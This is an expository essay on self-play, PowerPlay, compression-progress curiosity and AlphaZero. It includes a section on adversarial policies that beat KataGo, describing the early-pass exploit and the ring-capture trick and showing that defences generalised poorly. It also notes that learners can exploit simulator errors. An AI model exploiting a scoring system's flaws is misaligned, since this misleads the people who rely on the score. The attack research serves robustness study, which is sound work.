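In a game with ten replies to each move, a move that had a payoff of 0.9 in its only test has an expected value of 0.10. A move whose lowest payoff in eight tests was 0.3 has an expected value of 0.22, so it is the better choice despite its lower observed payoff. As n grows, the deep rule's advantage over no training approaches 37%, while the broad rule's advantage approaches zero.

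The deep rule still loses on many individual functions. In a two-move game, suppose the replies to move 1 score 0.3 and 0.9, and the replies to move 2 score 0.1 and 0.2. The deep rule finds that move 1 is worth 0.3, below the 0.333 expected from an untested move, so it switches to move 2 and gets 0.1. The broad rule compares 0.3 with 0.1 and keeps move 1. Wolpert and Macready used ten million random draws for each game size to estimate the share of functions on which the deep rule does at least as well as the broad rule. The share fell from roughly 74% in small games to 62% in large ones.

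The ranking of the two rules also depends on the final opponent. If the champion meets a random reply instead of the worst one, the broad rule wins when there are three moves and three replies, averaging 0.583 against 0.568. Wolpert and Macready also considered opponents between these extremes, who know only a fraction of the payoffs. For the training record in the 16-function example, move 2 leads move 1 by 1/4 whether the opponent knows a quarter of the payoffs or all of them. A free lunch therefore requires a score that depends on payoffs outside the training record, but not a perfect antagonist. The worst-case score is the example Wolpert and Macready work out in full.

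### What the theorem proves

The introduction to *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* states that some self-play algorithms are superior to others "for all problems". The general proof supports only a claim about averages. For each possible record, it averages the worst-case values of the two rules' champions over the payoff functions that fit the record, then averages the results over records.

In the 16-function example, the sensible choosing rule does at least as well as the perverse one on every function, provided they break ties in the same way. This no longer holds with a third payoff value. Suppose the payoffs are 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and one test of each move gives 2/3 for move 1 and 1 for move 2. The sensible rule picks move 2, which has the higher expected value. If the untried reply to move 2 pays 1/3 and the untried reply to move 1 pays 1, the sensible rule scores 1/3 and the perverse rule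 scores 2/3. Some pairs of methods do fit the stronger wording. A trivial example is two programs that know every payoff, one of which picks the best move and the other the worst.

The theorem qualifies the earlier conclusion that the choice of practice cannot matter on a uniform average. In self-play it does matter, and a program can benefit without prior knowledge of the game. Choosing well still requires knowing how the final match will work, because the deep rule is better in small games only against a sufficiently hostile opponent.

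The distribution stays fixed throughout, since the payoff function is the same from the first training game to the final match and the average always gives every function equal weight. The program chooses which entries of a fixed table to inspect. It gains by inspecting entries that suit the worst-case objective, and the gain stops growing once it knows the whole table. With ten moves and ten replies, even complete knowledge raises the average score only to 0.248.

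The gain is also tiny in games of realistic size. With a million moves and a million replies to each, an untested move is worth about one millionth on average, and the deep rule raises this to about 1.4 millionths. The strength of self-play programs at games such as Go must therefore come mostly from regularities in those games.

### Why the free lunch disappears in biological evolution

Wolpert and Macready represent biological coevolution differently from self-play, although it resembles self-play with many species or genes in place of two players. At each step, every species has a strategy and a frequency, which is its share of the population. The function f takes the current strategies and the previous frequencies and returns the probabilities of the new frequencies. The rules by which species form their strategies serve as the search algorithm.

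In biological evolution, a species succeeds or fails by the frequencies it actually reaches, and nobody picks a champion at the end to face the worst possible rival. Those frequencies are part of the search's record, so the score again depends only on what the search has seen. Wolpert and Macready also assume that a population never returns to exactly the same combination of strategies and frequencies, which they consider a reasonable approximation for real organisms. The original theorem then applies, and any two sets of strategy-making rules do equally well on average over all functions f.

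This result does not imply that natural selection achieves nothing, because the average includes worlds in which faster predators starve and camouflage attracts attention.

### Free lunches for other kinds of goal

A coevolutionary search may seek something other than a worst-case champion. Service and Tauritz (2008), in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, proposed classifying algorithms by their *solution concept*, the type of solution they seek. Service's thesis lists several, including the candidate with the best average result over all tests, the set of all candidates that no single rival beats on every test, and the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

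Their framework ranks candidates in a way that works for all these goals. A candidate may count as a solution among a few rivals and tests but not among more. Candidate A ranks above candidate B if every group of rivals and tests in which B counts as a solution is contained in a larger group in which A does too. For each payoff function, arrows from lower-ranked to higher-ranked candidates form a graph, and a search ends at some point on that graph.

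To test for free lunches, Service fixes the rule that picks the final candidate and compares two search rules. A goal has no free lunch if, for any two search rules, the payoff functions can be matched one to one so that running the first rule on any function and the second rule on its partner leads to equivalent points of identically shaped graphs. Every possible level of performance then occurs equally often for both rules. Service acknowledges that this ranking is too coarse for Wolpert and Macready's case. A higher-ranked candidate always has a better worst-case value, but the reverse does not always hold. He suggests comparing the worst-case values directly for that goal.

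Whether a free lunch exists depends on the goal. In *No Free Lunch Theorem and Black-Box Complexity Analysis for Adversarial Optimisation* (2024), Lehre and Lin studied two-player zero-sum games in which exactly one pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium. They counted the queries a search makes before it tries either player's equilibrium move, and proved that all algorithms need the same number on average over any set of such games that is closed under permutation of each player's moves. They contrast this goal with the worst-case goal and with the goal of finding a candidate that does at least as well as every rival on every test, for which Service and Tauritz had found another free lunch.

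The tie depends on their way of counting as well as on the goal. In the proof, they cross out the row and column of each pair already queried, so the search continues in a smaller table of the same kind. Without that step, the tie can fail. In a game with three moves on each side, a search that changes both moves at every query needs 1.56 queries on average, while one that keeps the first player's move fixed needs 1.67.

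Lehre and Lin conclude that, in practice, competition helps only when a game has structure that an algorithm can use, and that some structures make matters worse. They consider games in which each strategy is a string of n bits. In one class of these games, most replies have the same effect but a rare reply can decide the game, and every algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with n. In another game, which they call Diagonal, the number grows only in proportion to n for the best algorithms.

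## PowerPlay: a program that invents problems it cannot yet solve

Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* (2011) proposes an algorithm that invents its own problems, whereas in self-play the program chooses which games to practise but the payoff table and final match stay the same. The algorithm starts with a very simple problem solver and looks for a problem that this solver fails but a slightly changed version solves. It then adds the problem to a list, and every later version has to solve everything on the list. Schmidhuber took the idea from infants, who set themselves small challenges and lose interest once they have mastered them. He argues in *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012) that a human teacher could not easily choose the problems, because teachers generally don't know which ones a network cannot solve yet but could quickly learn.

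### The acceptance rule

In its simplest form, a PowerPlay task consists of an input, a required output, a time limit and a limit on the solver's length. Some tasks have a checking program instead of a required output. For example, the program might use a record of a robot arm's movements to check whether the arm reached its target without hitting anything.

Suppose the current solver s can already solve the tasks T₁ to Tₙ. A search algorithm runs many short candidate programs, and each has a limited time to do three jobs. It writes a new task T, changes s into a new solver s′, and tries to demonstrate that

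s fails T, and s′ solves T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and T.

The first candidate to succeed ends the round. Its task joins the list, its solver replaces the old one, and the search starts again.

Because of the limits on time and length, solving an old task more efficiently can count as a new task. If the solver needs 30 steps to answer a question, answering it within 20 is something it cannot yet do. Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum improvement so that the program does not spend all its time on tiny speed-ups.

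The order of the search matters because only the first successful pair counts. PowerPlay can use a method that Schmidhuber described in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, which gives each candidate program a share of the running time that halves with every extra bit of its length. If no candidate succeeds, the total time doubles. A program of L bits that needs τ steps therefore gets enough time once the total reaches

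τ · 2^L

A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes after about 1.0 million total search steps, while a 15-bit program that needs 100 steps finishes after about 3.3 million. PowerPlay would accept the shorter program's task, even though that program takes longer to run.

The step count includes rechecking the old tasks. If the shorter program's change to the solver required another 9,000 steps of rechecking, the search would not finish running that program until about 10.2 million steps in, and it would find the longer program first. PowerPlay can reduce rechecking by recording which parts of the solver each task uses and retesting only the tasks that a change might affect. It therefore tends to find changes that don't affect most old solutions.

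Schmidhuber argues that searching for a task and a solver together can be much easier than searching for a solver alone, because the program is free to pick a task whose solution is easy to find.

### An example with sums

Suppose a task gives the solver two numbers and requires a particular answer, within 100 steps unless the task specifies fewer. The first solver always answers 0. The search might then go as follows:

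| Proposed task | Current answer | Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 → 4 | 0 | Answer with the first number | Accepted (task 1) |
| 7, 0 → 7 | 7 | None needed | Rejected: already solved |
| 4, 3 → 7 | 4 | Always answer 7 | Rejected: fails task 1 |
| 4, 3 → 7 | 4 | Count up from the first number | Accepted (task 2) |
| 5, 2 → 7 | 7 | None needed | Rejected: already solved |
| 4, 3 → 7 in one step | 7, in three steps | Look up single-digit sums in a table | Accepted (task 3) |
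| 2, 2 → 5 | 4 | Store an exception for this pair | Accepted (task 4) |

PowerPlay rejects the task "5, 2 → 7" because the solver would learn nothing from it. The solver never trained on 5 and 2, but its counting rule generalises and already gives the required answer.

The last task is legitimate because each task includes its required answer, and the program can set that answer to anything. On an exam with all 100 sums of two single digits, the solver's score falls from 100 to 99, while its list of solved tasks grows from three to four. The error is permanent because every later solver must also answer 5 when given 2 and 2.

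### What the rule guarantees

The rule guarantees that the list of solved tasks grows with every successful round and that no task ever drops off it. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, so this is a real advantage. (Whether a growing list is a good definition of improvement is a separate question.)

The guarantee is narrower in a changing environment, where the program cannot repeat an old situation exactly. PowerPlay then replays the recorded inputs and checks that the new solver responds with the same actions as before. This shows that the solver has kept its old behaviour, but the behaviour may no longer achieve the goal. Schmidhuber also describes a looser variant that adds up the costs of all the tasks and accepts any change that lowers the total by more than a set amount, so the solver can forget some of what it has learned.

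The rule does not guarantee that the tasks are useful, that the next one will come soon, or that the solver will do well on tasks set by people. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the invented tasks will not help with some outside tasks and may even slow down the search for a solution, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem. He suggests that people occasionally insert their own tasks to push the program in a useful direction. They could also copy the solver and adapt the copy to an outside problem without requiring it to remember its old tasks.

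The rule does not account for side effects either. Schmidhuber advises against releasing a general version onto a computer network, especially if it could control physical devices or acquire more computing power. He expects such a system to keep changing in ways that are hard to predict. Its curiosity could conflict with what people want or destroy the system itself.

### The comparison with Gödel's axiom systems

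Schmidhuber compares PowerPlay to repeatedly extending an axiom system. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent axiom system of sufficient power leaves some true statement unprovable. Mathematicians can add this statement as a new axiom. The stronger system still proves all the old theorems, but it has an unprovable truth of its own, so they can repeat the step. Schmidhuber treats PowerPlay's solver as a procedure for proving theorems, and each round must make a new theorem provable while keeping the old ones provable.

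The comparison fits the way both sequences accumulate, but Gödel's method constructs the next statement directly from the axioms, whereas PowerPlay has to search for its next task and may not find one. Gödel's statement is also true, while PowerPlay will accept a false task such as "2, 2 → 5".

A solver of fixed size also has to stop improving eventually. Each accepted solver differs from all the earlier ones, because every earlier one fails at least one task that the new one solves. A solver stored in B bits has only 2^B possible versions, so it can never complete 2^B rounds. This limit is large, since even 100 bits allow about 10^30 versions, but a solver could keep improving forever only if its storage could grow without limit.

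### The objection from trivial tasks

Schmidhuber asks what prevents PowerPlay from inventing trivial tasks forever. It could invent a new question each time and store an arbitrary answer in an unused part of the solver. Such tasks are easy to check because the stored answer doesn't interfere with any old solution.

He replies that the search has to keep finding tasks that the solver can't yet generalise to. For example, copying the input to the output is an acceptable task at first. Once the solver has a general copying routine, it can already do every other copying task, so PowerPlay has to find a different kind of task. He also expects tasks that reuse existing code to be easier to find than tasks that need new code. When storage runs out, the solver has to compress its old solutions so that one piece of code serves several tasks.

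This is a good answer to the worry that PowerPlay will repeat one easy pattern, but it is less convincing for exceptions. In the example with sums, the first two tasks only require the solver to keep its answers to 4 + 0 and 4 + 3. A wrong answer to any of the other 98 single-digit sums counts as a valid new task because it breaks the solver's generalisation. A list of stored answers also never generalises, so storing one does not stop the next from counting as a new task. If each entry takes 100 bits, a megabyte holds 80,000 of them.

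Running out of storage does not force the solver to find general rules either. If the stored answers are random, they almost certainly cannot be compressed, and the search stalls. PowerPlay's search order is a better protection against random tasks, because it favors short programs, which tend to write tasks with some regularity. The designer's choice of programming language and task space determines which regularities come first.

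### Experiments with two small networks

In *First Experiments with PowerPlay* (2012), Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tested the algorithm on two neural networks. The first network gave each point in a square one of two labels. About half of the search time went to simplifying the network by shrinking its weights, and the other half went to new tasks. Each new task required the network to reverse its label for one point without changing any label it had already learned.

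At first the boundary between the two labels was nearly straight. After a few tasks it began to curve, and it grew more complicated as the list of tasks got longer. Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as a move from simple skills to harder ones, which happens because the easy tasks run out. But each new label was the opposite of the network's previous output, and nothing outside the network made one label more correct than the other. The boundary had to bend to fit a growing set of these exceptions.

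The second network moved a small window around a photograph of the city of Lugano. It had 20 groups of four neurons and 1,120 connections, and the window gave it 25 brightness readings from an area of 81 by 81 pixels. To invent a task, the program chose new input numbers and checked that the network did not halt in time on them. It then altered a few weights at random until the network did halt. The internal state in which the network stopped became the task's answer, which later versions had to reproduce.

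In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the network learned 340 tasks. Only 67 were new sequences of window movements. The other 273 were compressions, which reduced either the size of the weights or the number of times the network used its connections. The search tried changing between one and 15 weights at a time. Successful changes for new skills averaged 2.9 weights, although a typical task used about 600 connections. This supports Schmidhuber's prediction that PowerPlay would favour small changes that are quick to check. Old tasks also tended to need less computation as the run went on.

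The experiment shows that the algorithm runs and that the list grows without the network forgetting what it had learned. It gives little evidence about whether the skills were useful, because the network was checked only against answers it had produced itself. Srivastava and colleagues set no outside tasks, so they did not test the hypothesis that a network trained this way would learn such tasks faster. They left that for later work.

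Other evidence suggests this kind of transfer is possible. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber first trained a program to write a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. The program then reused part of what it had learned to find a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and solved it for up to 30 disks, which takes over a billion moves. The earlier solution made the search about 1,000 times faster. However, a person had chosen the first task as preparation, and both tasks call for recursion, in which a program calls itself.

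Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, came closer to testing self-chosen activities. They left 13 AI agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each, telling them to be curious but assigning no goal. Afterwards the agents generally did better than inexperienced ones on four set tasks, such as building a tall tower. When the researchers deleted an agent's notes on a technique, it did worse on the task that needed it. Deleting a false belief improved performance, but PowerPlay's strict rule would forbid that deletion if the belief were the answer to an accepted task. The agents did not follow that rule, and they ran on language models that had already learned a great deal from people, so the result cannot show how much a solver that started with almost nothing would gain.

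### Compression progress

PowerPlay is a simplified version of a theory of curiosity that Schmidhuber had been developing since 1990. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent whenever it finds a shorter description of everything it has observed so far. If C(p, h) is the cost of describing the history h with the compressor p, the reward for replacing an old compressor with a new one is

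r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Suppose the old compressor needs 600,000 bits to describe a history, and the agent notices a pattern that reduces this to 450,000. The reward is 150,000. The agent earns nothing more from that pattern once its compressor fully uses it. The old and new compressors have to describe the same history, since otherwise easily compressed new data could look like learning.

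Like Schmidhuber's 1991 reward for better predictions, this reward gives the agent no reason to keep watching pure noise, which never becomes more compressible. It also gives the agent no reason to stay in a dark room, where there is soon nothing left to compress. The agent looks for data that it cannot compress yet but soon will. Schmidhuber uses the same principle to explain science, art and jokes. For example, Newton's law of gravity compresses many observations of falling objects into one short formula.

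PowerPlay and the compression agent both look for something just beyond their present ability, but their designers fix different things in advance:

| | PowerPlay | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|
| Space of tasks | A set of permitted task descriptions | Whatever the agent can do and observe in its environment |
| Cost measure | Search time, plus limits on the solver's time and length | Length of the description, sometimes with running time added |
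| Verifier | Each task's own test, plus checks on all earlier tasks | A comparison of two compressors on the same history |
| What it keeps | Solved tasks and their solutions | The whole history, including what it cannot yet explain |

The compression agent also tries to maximize its total future reward, whereas PowerPlay takes the first acceptable task it finds. Schmidhuber acknowledges that PowerPlay may therefore spend its time on easy tasks and put off a harder one with a larger benefit. He accepts this because the ideal compression agent is impossible to compute, and practical approximations have to maximize a reward that shrinks as they learn.

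Another practical drawback of the compression reward is that the agent finds out what an experience was worth only after learning from it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that a self-improving system needs to forecast this value instead. They studied strings drawn at random under three mathematical assumptions and asked when a string that had already yielded some compression would yield more. Under two of the assumptions, the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each additional bit of model complexity searched without one. The best choice is therefore whatever produced a breakthrough most recently, and the size of that breakthrough matters little. They consider choosing what a system should generate next an open problem, though Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining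 with Zero Data*, reward a program generator for a related measure of learning progress.

A version of the trivial-task objection also applies to compression progress. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits it to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator turns a secret seed of 1,000 bits into a string of 2,000 bits that looks random. An agent that sees only the string has to store all 2,000 bits. If it then learns the seed, it can store the seed and a short copy of the generator instead, so it receives a reward of nearly 1,000 bits for a discovery that would interest almost nobody. Longer seeds and strings would make the reward arbitrarily large.

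The trick depends on how the agent scores descriptions. If only length counts, the agent could already have described the string by storing its first 1,000 or so bits and a short program that tries every possible seed until one fits. Learning the seed would then barely shorten the description. Schmidhuber also proposes a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time. Trying 2^1,000 seeds then adds about as much to the score as another 1,000 bits would, so the reward for learning the seed is large again. Looks puts the gain in this case at only about the logarithm of the seed's length, but his figure seems to leave out the bits that the agent must store to recognise the right seed.

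Looks's remedy is to weight the data by importance, so that compressing books or pictures of faces earns a reward and compressing pseudorandom strings earns none. Someone would have to choose those weights before the agent began to learn.

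## AlphaZero: self-made opponents under fixed rules

PowerPlay could accept "2, 2 → 5" because each of its tasks came with its own required answer. A program that learns chess by self-play can't define success for itself, because the rules determine who has won. The best-known such program is DeepMind's AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. It started from random play and used no human games.

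### The training loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its parameters are random at first, so neither output is useful yet.

Before each move, the program explores continuations with *Monte Carlo tree search*. It repeatedly plays forward from the current position, favouring moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good positions so far and that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate of the result to update the average value of each move that led there. The shares of visits that the moves receive form a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's original set because the search takes the opponent's replies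 into account.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds a strong reply to A and spends 20% of its visits on A, 70% on B and 10% on C. The program picks its move from these new probabilities and plays both sides of the game in this way to the end. The rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

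l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted 0.4 and the player lost, this term is 1.96. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. It is 1.175 in the example and would fall to 0.802 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

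The search relies on the network's estimates, so it can miss a danger if those estimates are wrong in every line it explores. The game result can correct such an error, but only if the danger materialises in some of the training games.

### How the opponents become a curriculum

A beginner who played only against a champion would lose nearly every game and learn little from the results. If a player wins with probability w and there are no draws, each result carries

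H(w) = −w log₂ w − (1 − w) log₂(1 − w)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the players are equal and about 0.08 bits when one of them wins 1% of the time. In self-play the two sides are always equal, so the results stay informative as the program improves. The positions also change, from the aimless ones of random play to those that arise between strong players.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, tested each new version, as Samuel's checkers program did. A new version had to win 55% of its games against the best earlier one before it could generate training games. Silver and colleagues dropped this test from AlphaZero, which always plays its latest version against itself without checking that it still beats older ones.

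AlphaZero changes only the distribution of opponents and positions it practises on, while the rules and the objective (the expected result of a game) stay fixed.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, with almost identical settings. Each network trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games and another 64 to train the network. AlphaZero then played 100-game matches at one minute per move against Stockfish, a leading chess program, Elmo, a leading shogi program, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

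| Game | Earlier program overtaken in training | Match opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, in under 2 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing which ones to examine. AlphaZero had also rediscovered the 12 openings that people play most often, and it beat Stockfish in matches that started from each of them. Stockfish was not part of AlphaZero's training, so these matches measured more than AlphaZero's progress against its own earlier versions.

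### Why the no-free-lunch theorems allow this

The no-free-lunch theorems concern averages over all possible payoff functions, and chess is a single, highly structured one. An extra queen usually helps wherever the other pieces stand, so a network can apply what it learns in one position to millions of others. If a separate coin toss, made once and recorded in the rules, decided the result of each possible final position, self-play would still supply equal opponents and the rules would still score every game correctly. But the appearance of the board would not help the network predict the result, so it would gain little beyond what it could search or memorise.

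AlphaZero also succeeds because its feedback is correct, since its reward and an outside observer's judgement both depend on who won under the same rules. Those rules determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero's weights hold the results of computation and no outside observations. Wolpert and Macready's theorem on self-play explains almost none of this success, because the advantage it proves is tiny in games of this size.

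*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. That description is fair, because one method mastered three board games. But all three games have exact rules and no hidden information, so the result is weak evidence about tasks without those features.

### A learner that always wins and never improves

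Even with correct feedback, self-play can fail to improve a program. For example, a program that learns rock-paper-scissors by finding, in each round, the move that beats its previous version will cycle endlessly through rock, paper and scissors.

| Version | Move | Against the previous version | Against version 1 | Average against random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | Draw | 0 |
| 2 | Paper | Win | Win | 0 |
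| 3 | Scissors | Win | Loss | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | Win | Draw | 0 |

Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first. A chart of only wins over the previous version would show steady progress forever. The game is *non-transitive*, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

One remedy is to train against the whole history of earlier versions. In an idealised form, called *fictitious play*, each new version plays the best reply to the mixture of all past moves. The shares of rock, paper and scissors in the history approach one third each, and nobody can exploit a player who picks at random from that mixture. Any single version still plays only one move, so it loses to the move that beats it.

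In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) asked why self-play works in games such as Go even though cycles can defeat it. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height represents *transitive* strength, the kind that lets a better player reliably beat a worse one, and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, so a learner that gets past the middle should meet few cycles as it improves further.

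Czarnecki and colleagues proved that some games contain enormous cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In a long game, two players can use their early moves as a code while either of them can still win. If each player can send n bits, the moves can identify which of 2ⁿ strategies each is using, and the players can then play out a result arranged in advance for that pair. Any pattern of wins and losses among the strategies is therefore possible, including a cycle through all of them. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1,000 strategies. No sensible person would play these strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the middle of their spinning-top model, where height represents skill.

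The paper's evidence that cycles become rare among strong players comes from experiments with nine games, not from the proof. The results had the predicted shape. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, found the same shape in more than 10,000 matches between people, with the most cycling at intermediate ratings.

Czarnecki and colleagues also explain how a population of opponents helps. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, dynamite, that beat the other three. A learner that has to beat only its previous version may cycle through paper, scissors and rock without ever trying dynamite, but one that has to beat all three together must find dynamite. They prove that a learner that has to beat a whole population keeps improving if the population is at least as large as the group of cycling strategies it has to escape. These groups may be far too big for that in large games, so they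 recommend opponents that differ from one another.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, using a population of agents that practised in a "league" against current and past agents. The league also contained *exploiters*, agents trained to find weaknesses in particular opponents, even if the exploiters played poorly against others. As with AlphaZero, the rules of the game stayed fixed, and the league changed only who played whom.

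### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a weak player that could beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. KataGo was the strongest one publicly available, and it learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. A weak player should not be able to beat such a program if cycles had nearly vanished among strong players.

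The attacker started from random parameters and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its curriculum began with early, weak versions of KataGo, progressed to the latest one, and then moved to versions that searched more before each move.

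The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then programmed KataGo not to pass in such positions, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the corrected program exposed a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the whole ring.

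With no search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to this attacker. It lost 95.7% of games when searching with 4,096 visits per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate it is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacker is a poor Go player. In more than 2,300 public games on a Go server, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it and beat the first attacker by an even wider margin. So novices beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats novices. Another researcher, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, the strongest available on that server.

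This is hard to fit into the spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues' simplified model divides strategies into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Any cycle must therefore lie within one layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as beginners. The spinning top may still describe ordinary play, since records of people trying to win contain few opponents like the attacker, but it doesn't guarantee that strong self-play programs are no longer part of cycles.

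### Positions that self-play rarely visits

KataGo's feedback was correct throughout, because the rules score a captured ring properly whenever a game contains one. The trouble lies in how seldom self-play produces the decisive positions. Let d(s) be the share of training positions that are of type s, and e(s) the average squared error of the network's predictions there. Training reduces the average

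Σ d(s) · e(s)

Suppose one training position in ten million contains a ring in danger of capture. The squared error is at most 4, so even if the network is completely wrong about every such ring, the average error rises by at most 0.0000004. Two copies of KataGo misjudge these positions in the same way, so self-play doesn't push either copy toward them or away from them. The attacker makes these positions common, which changes the evaluation distribution after training has finished.

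The obvious defence is to add the missing positions to training. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and raised its win rate to 47% against a May 2023 version using 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two more. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A new or retrained attacker beat each defended program with some version of the ring trick:

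| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. For example, an attacker trained afresh against the nine-round program won 81% of games when that program used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Each defence also worked well against the attacks it had trained on, but it generalised badly to variants with a different ring size or a different shape of stones inside the ring, all of which amateurs handle easily.

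Rarity is therefore only part of the explanation. KataGo had many rings to learn from by 2024 and still had not learned a general rule about them. Since the weakness remained after a change of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program that plays only against an opponent with its own strength and habits may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games and fails elsewhere. They did not test this by training a Go program differently, but they suggest populations of opponents as one alternative. They also allow that a much deeper transformer might do better.

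The problem persists in recent work. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo as a reason to use programs that prove the outcome of a local fight instead of estimating it. It also notes that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn early. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in small poker games and several other games by letting an adversary remove some of their legal moves. The agents were brittle, and in the largest poker game a targeted adversary did 4.8 times as much damage as random removal. Further training did not restore their performance. Removing moves changes the rules, so these results show how closely the agents' skill depended on the exact game they had practised.

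### A billion-dollar bet on learning from experience

David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper, left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Fortune (2026) described him as one of the most dogmatic advocates of reinforcement learning, who often argued that no other method could take AI past human knowledge. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by its law firm, Cooley. Cooley says the company aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience.

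In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company had hired three of Silver's AlphaStar colleagues. One of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, is the first author of the spinning-top paper, so the company is aware that self-play can cycle through strategies without improving.

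In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, say that its learner will have no pre-training and will not imitate people, but will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". AlphaZero offers some support for this plan, since it surpassed human play without human examples. But AlphaZero was tested on the same games it practiced, and a computer can simulate a board game exactly. A simulated cell or economy may be wrong, and a learner can excel in the simulation by exploiting its errors.

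Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, shares Silver's enthusiasm for learning from experience but doubts that simulators can be enough. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so a learner has to keep updating its approximations. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do this.

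When no fixed rules determine who is right, designers have to invent a score. Schaul proposes having language models play many narrow "language games", each with its own scoring function, because a reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for language as a whole. Something still has to judge which games are worth playing, but he argues that this is easier than judging every answer, since one can drop a game after seeing what the model learns from it. The choice of games then determines much of what the model learns, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero.

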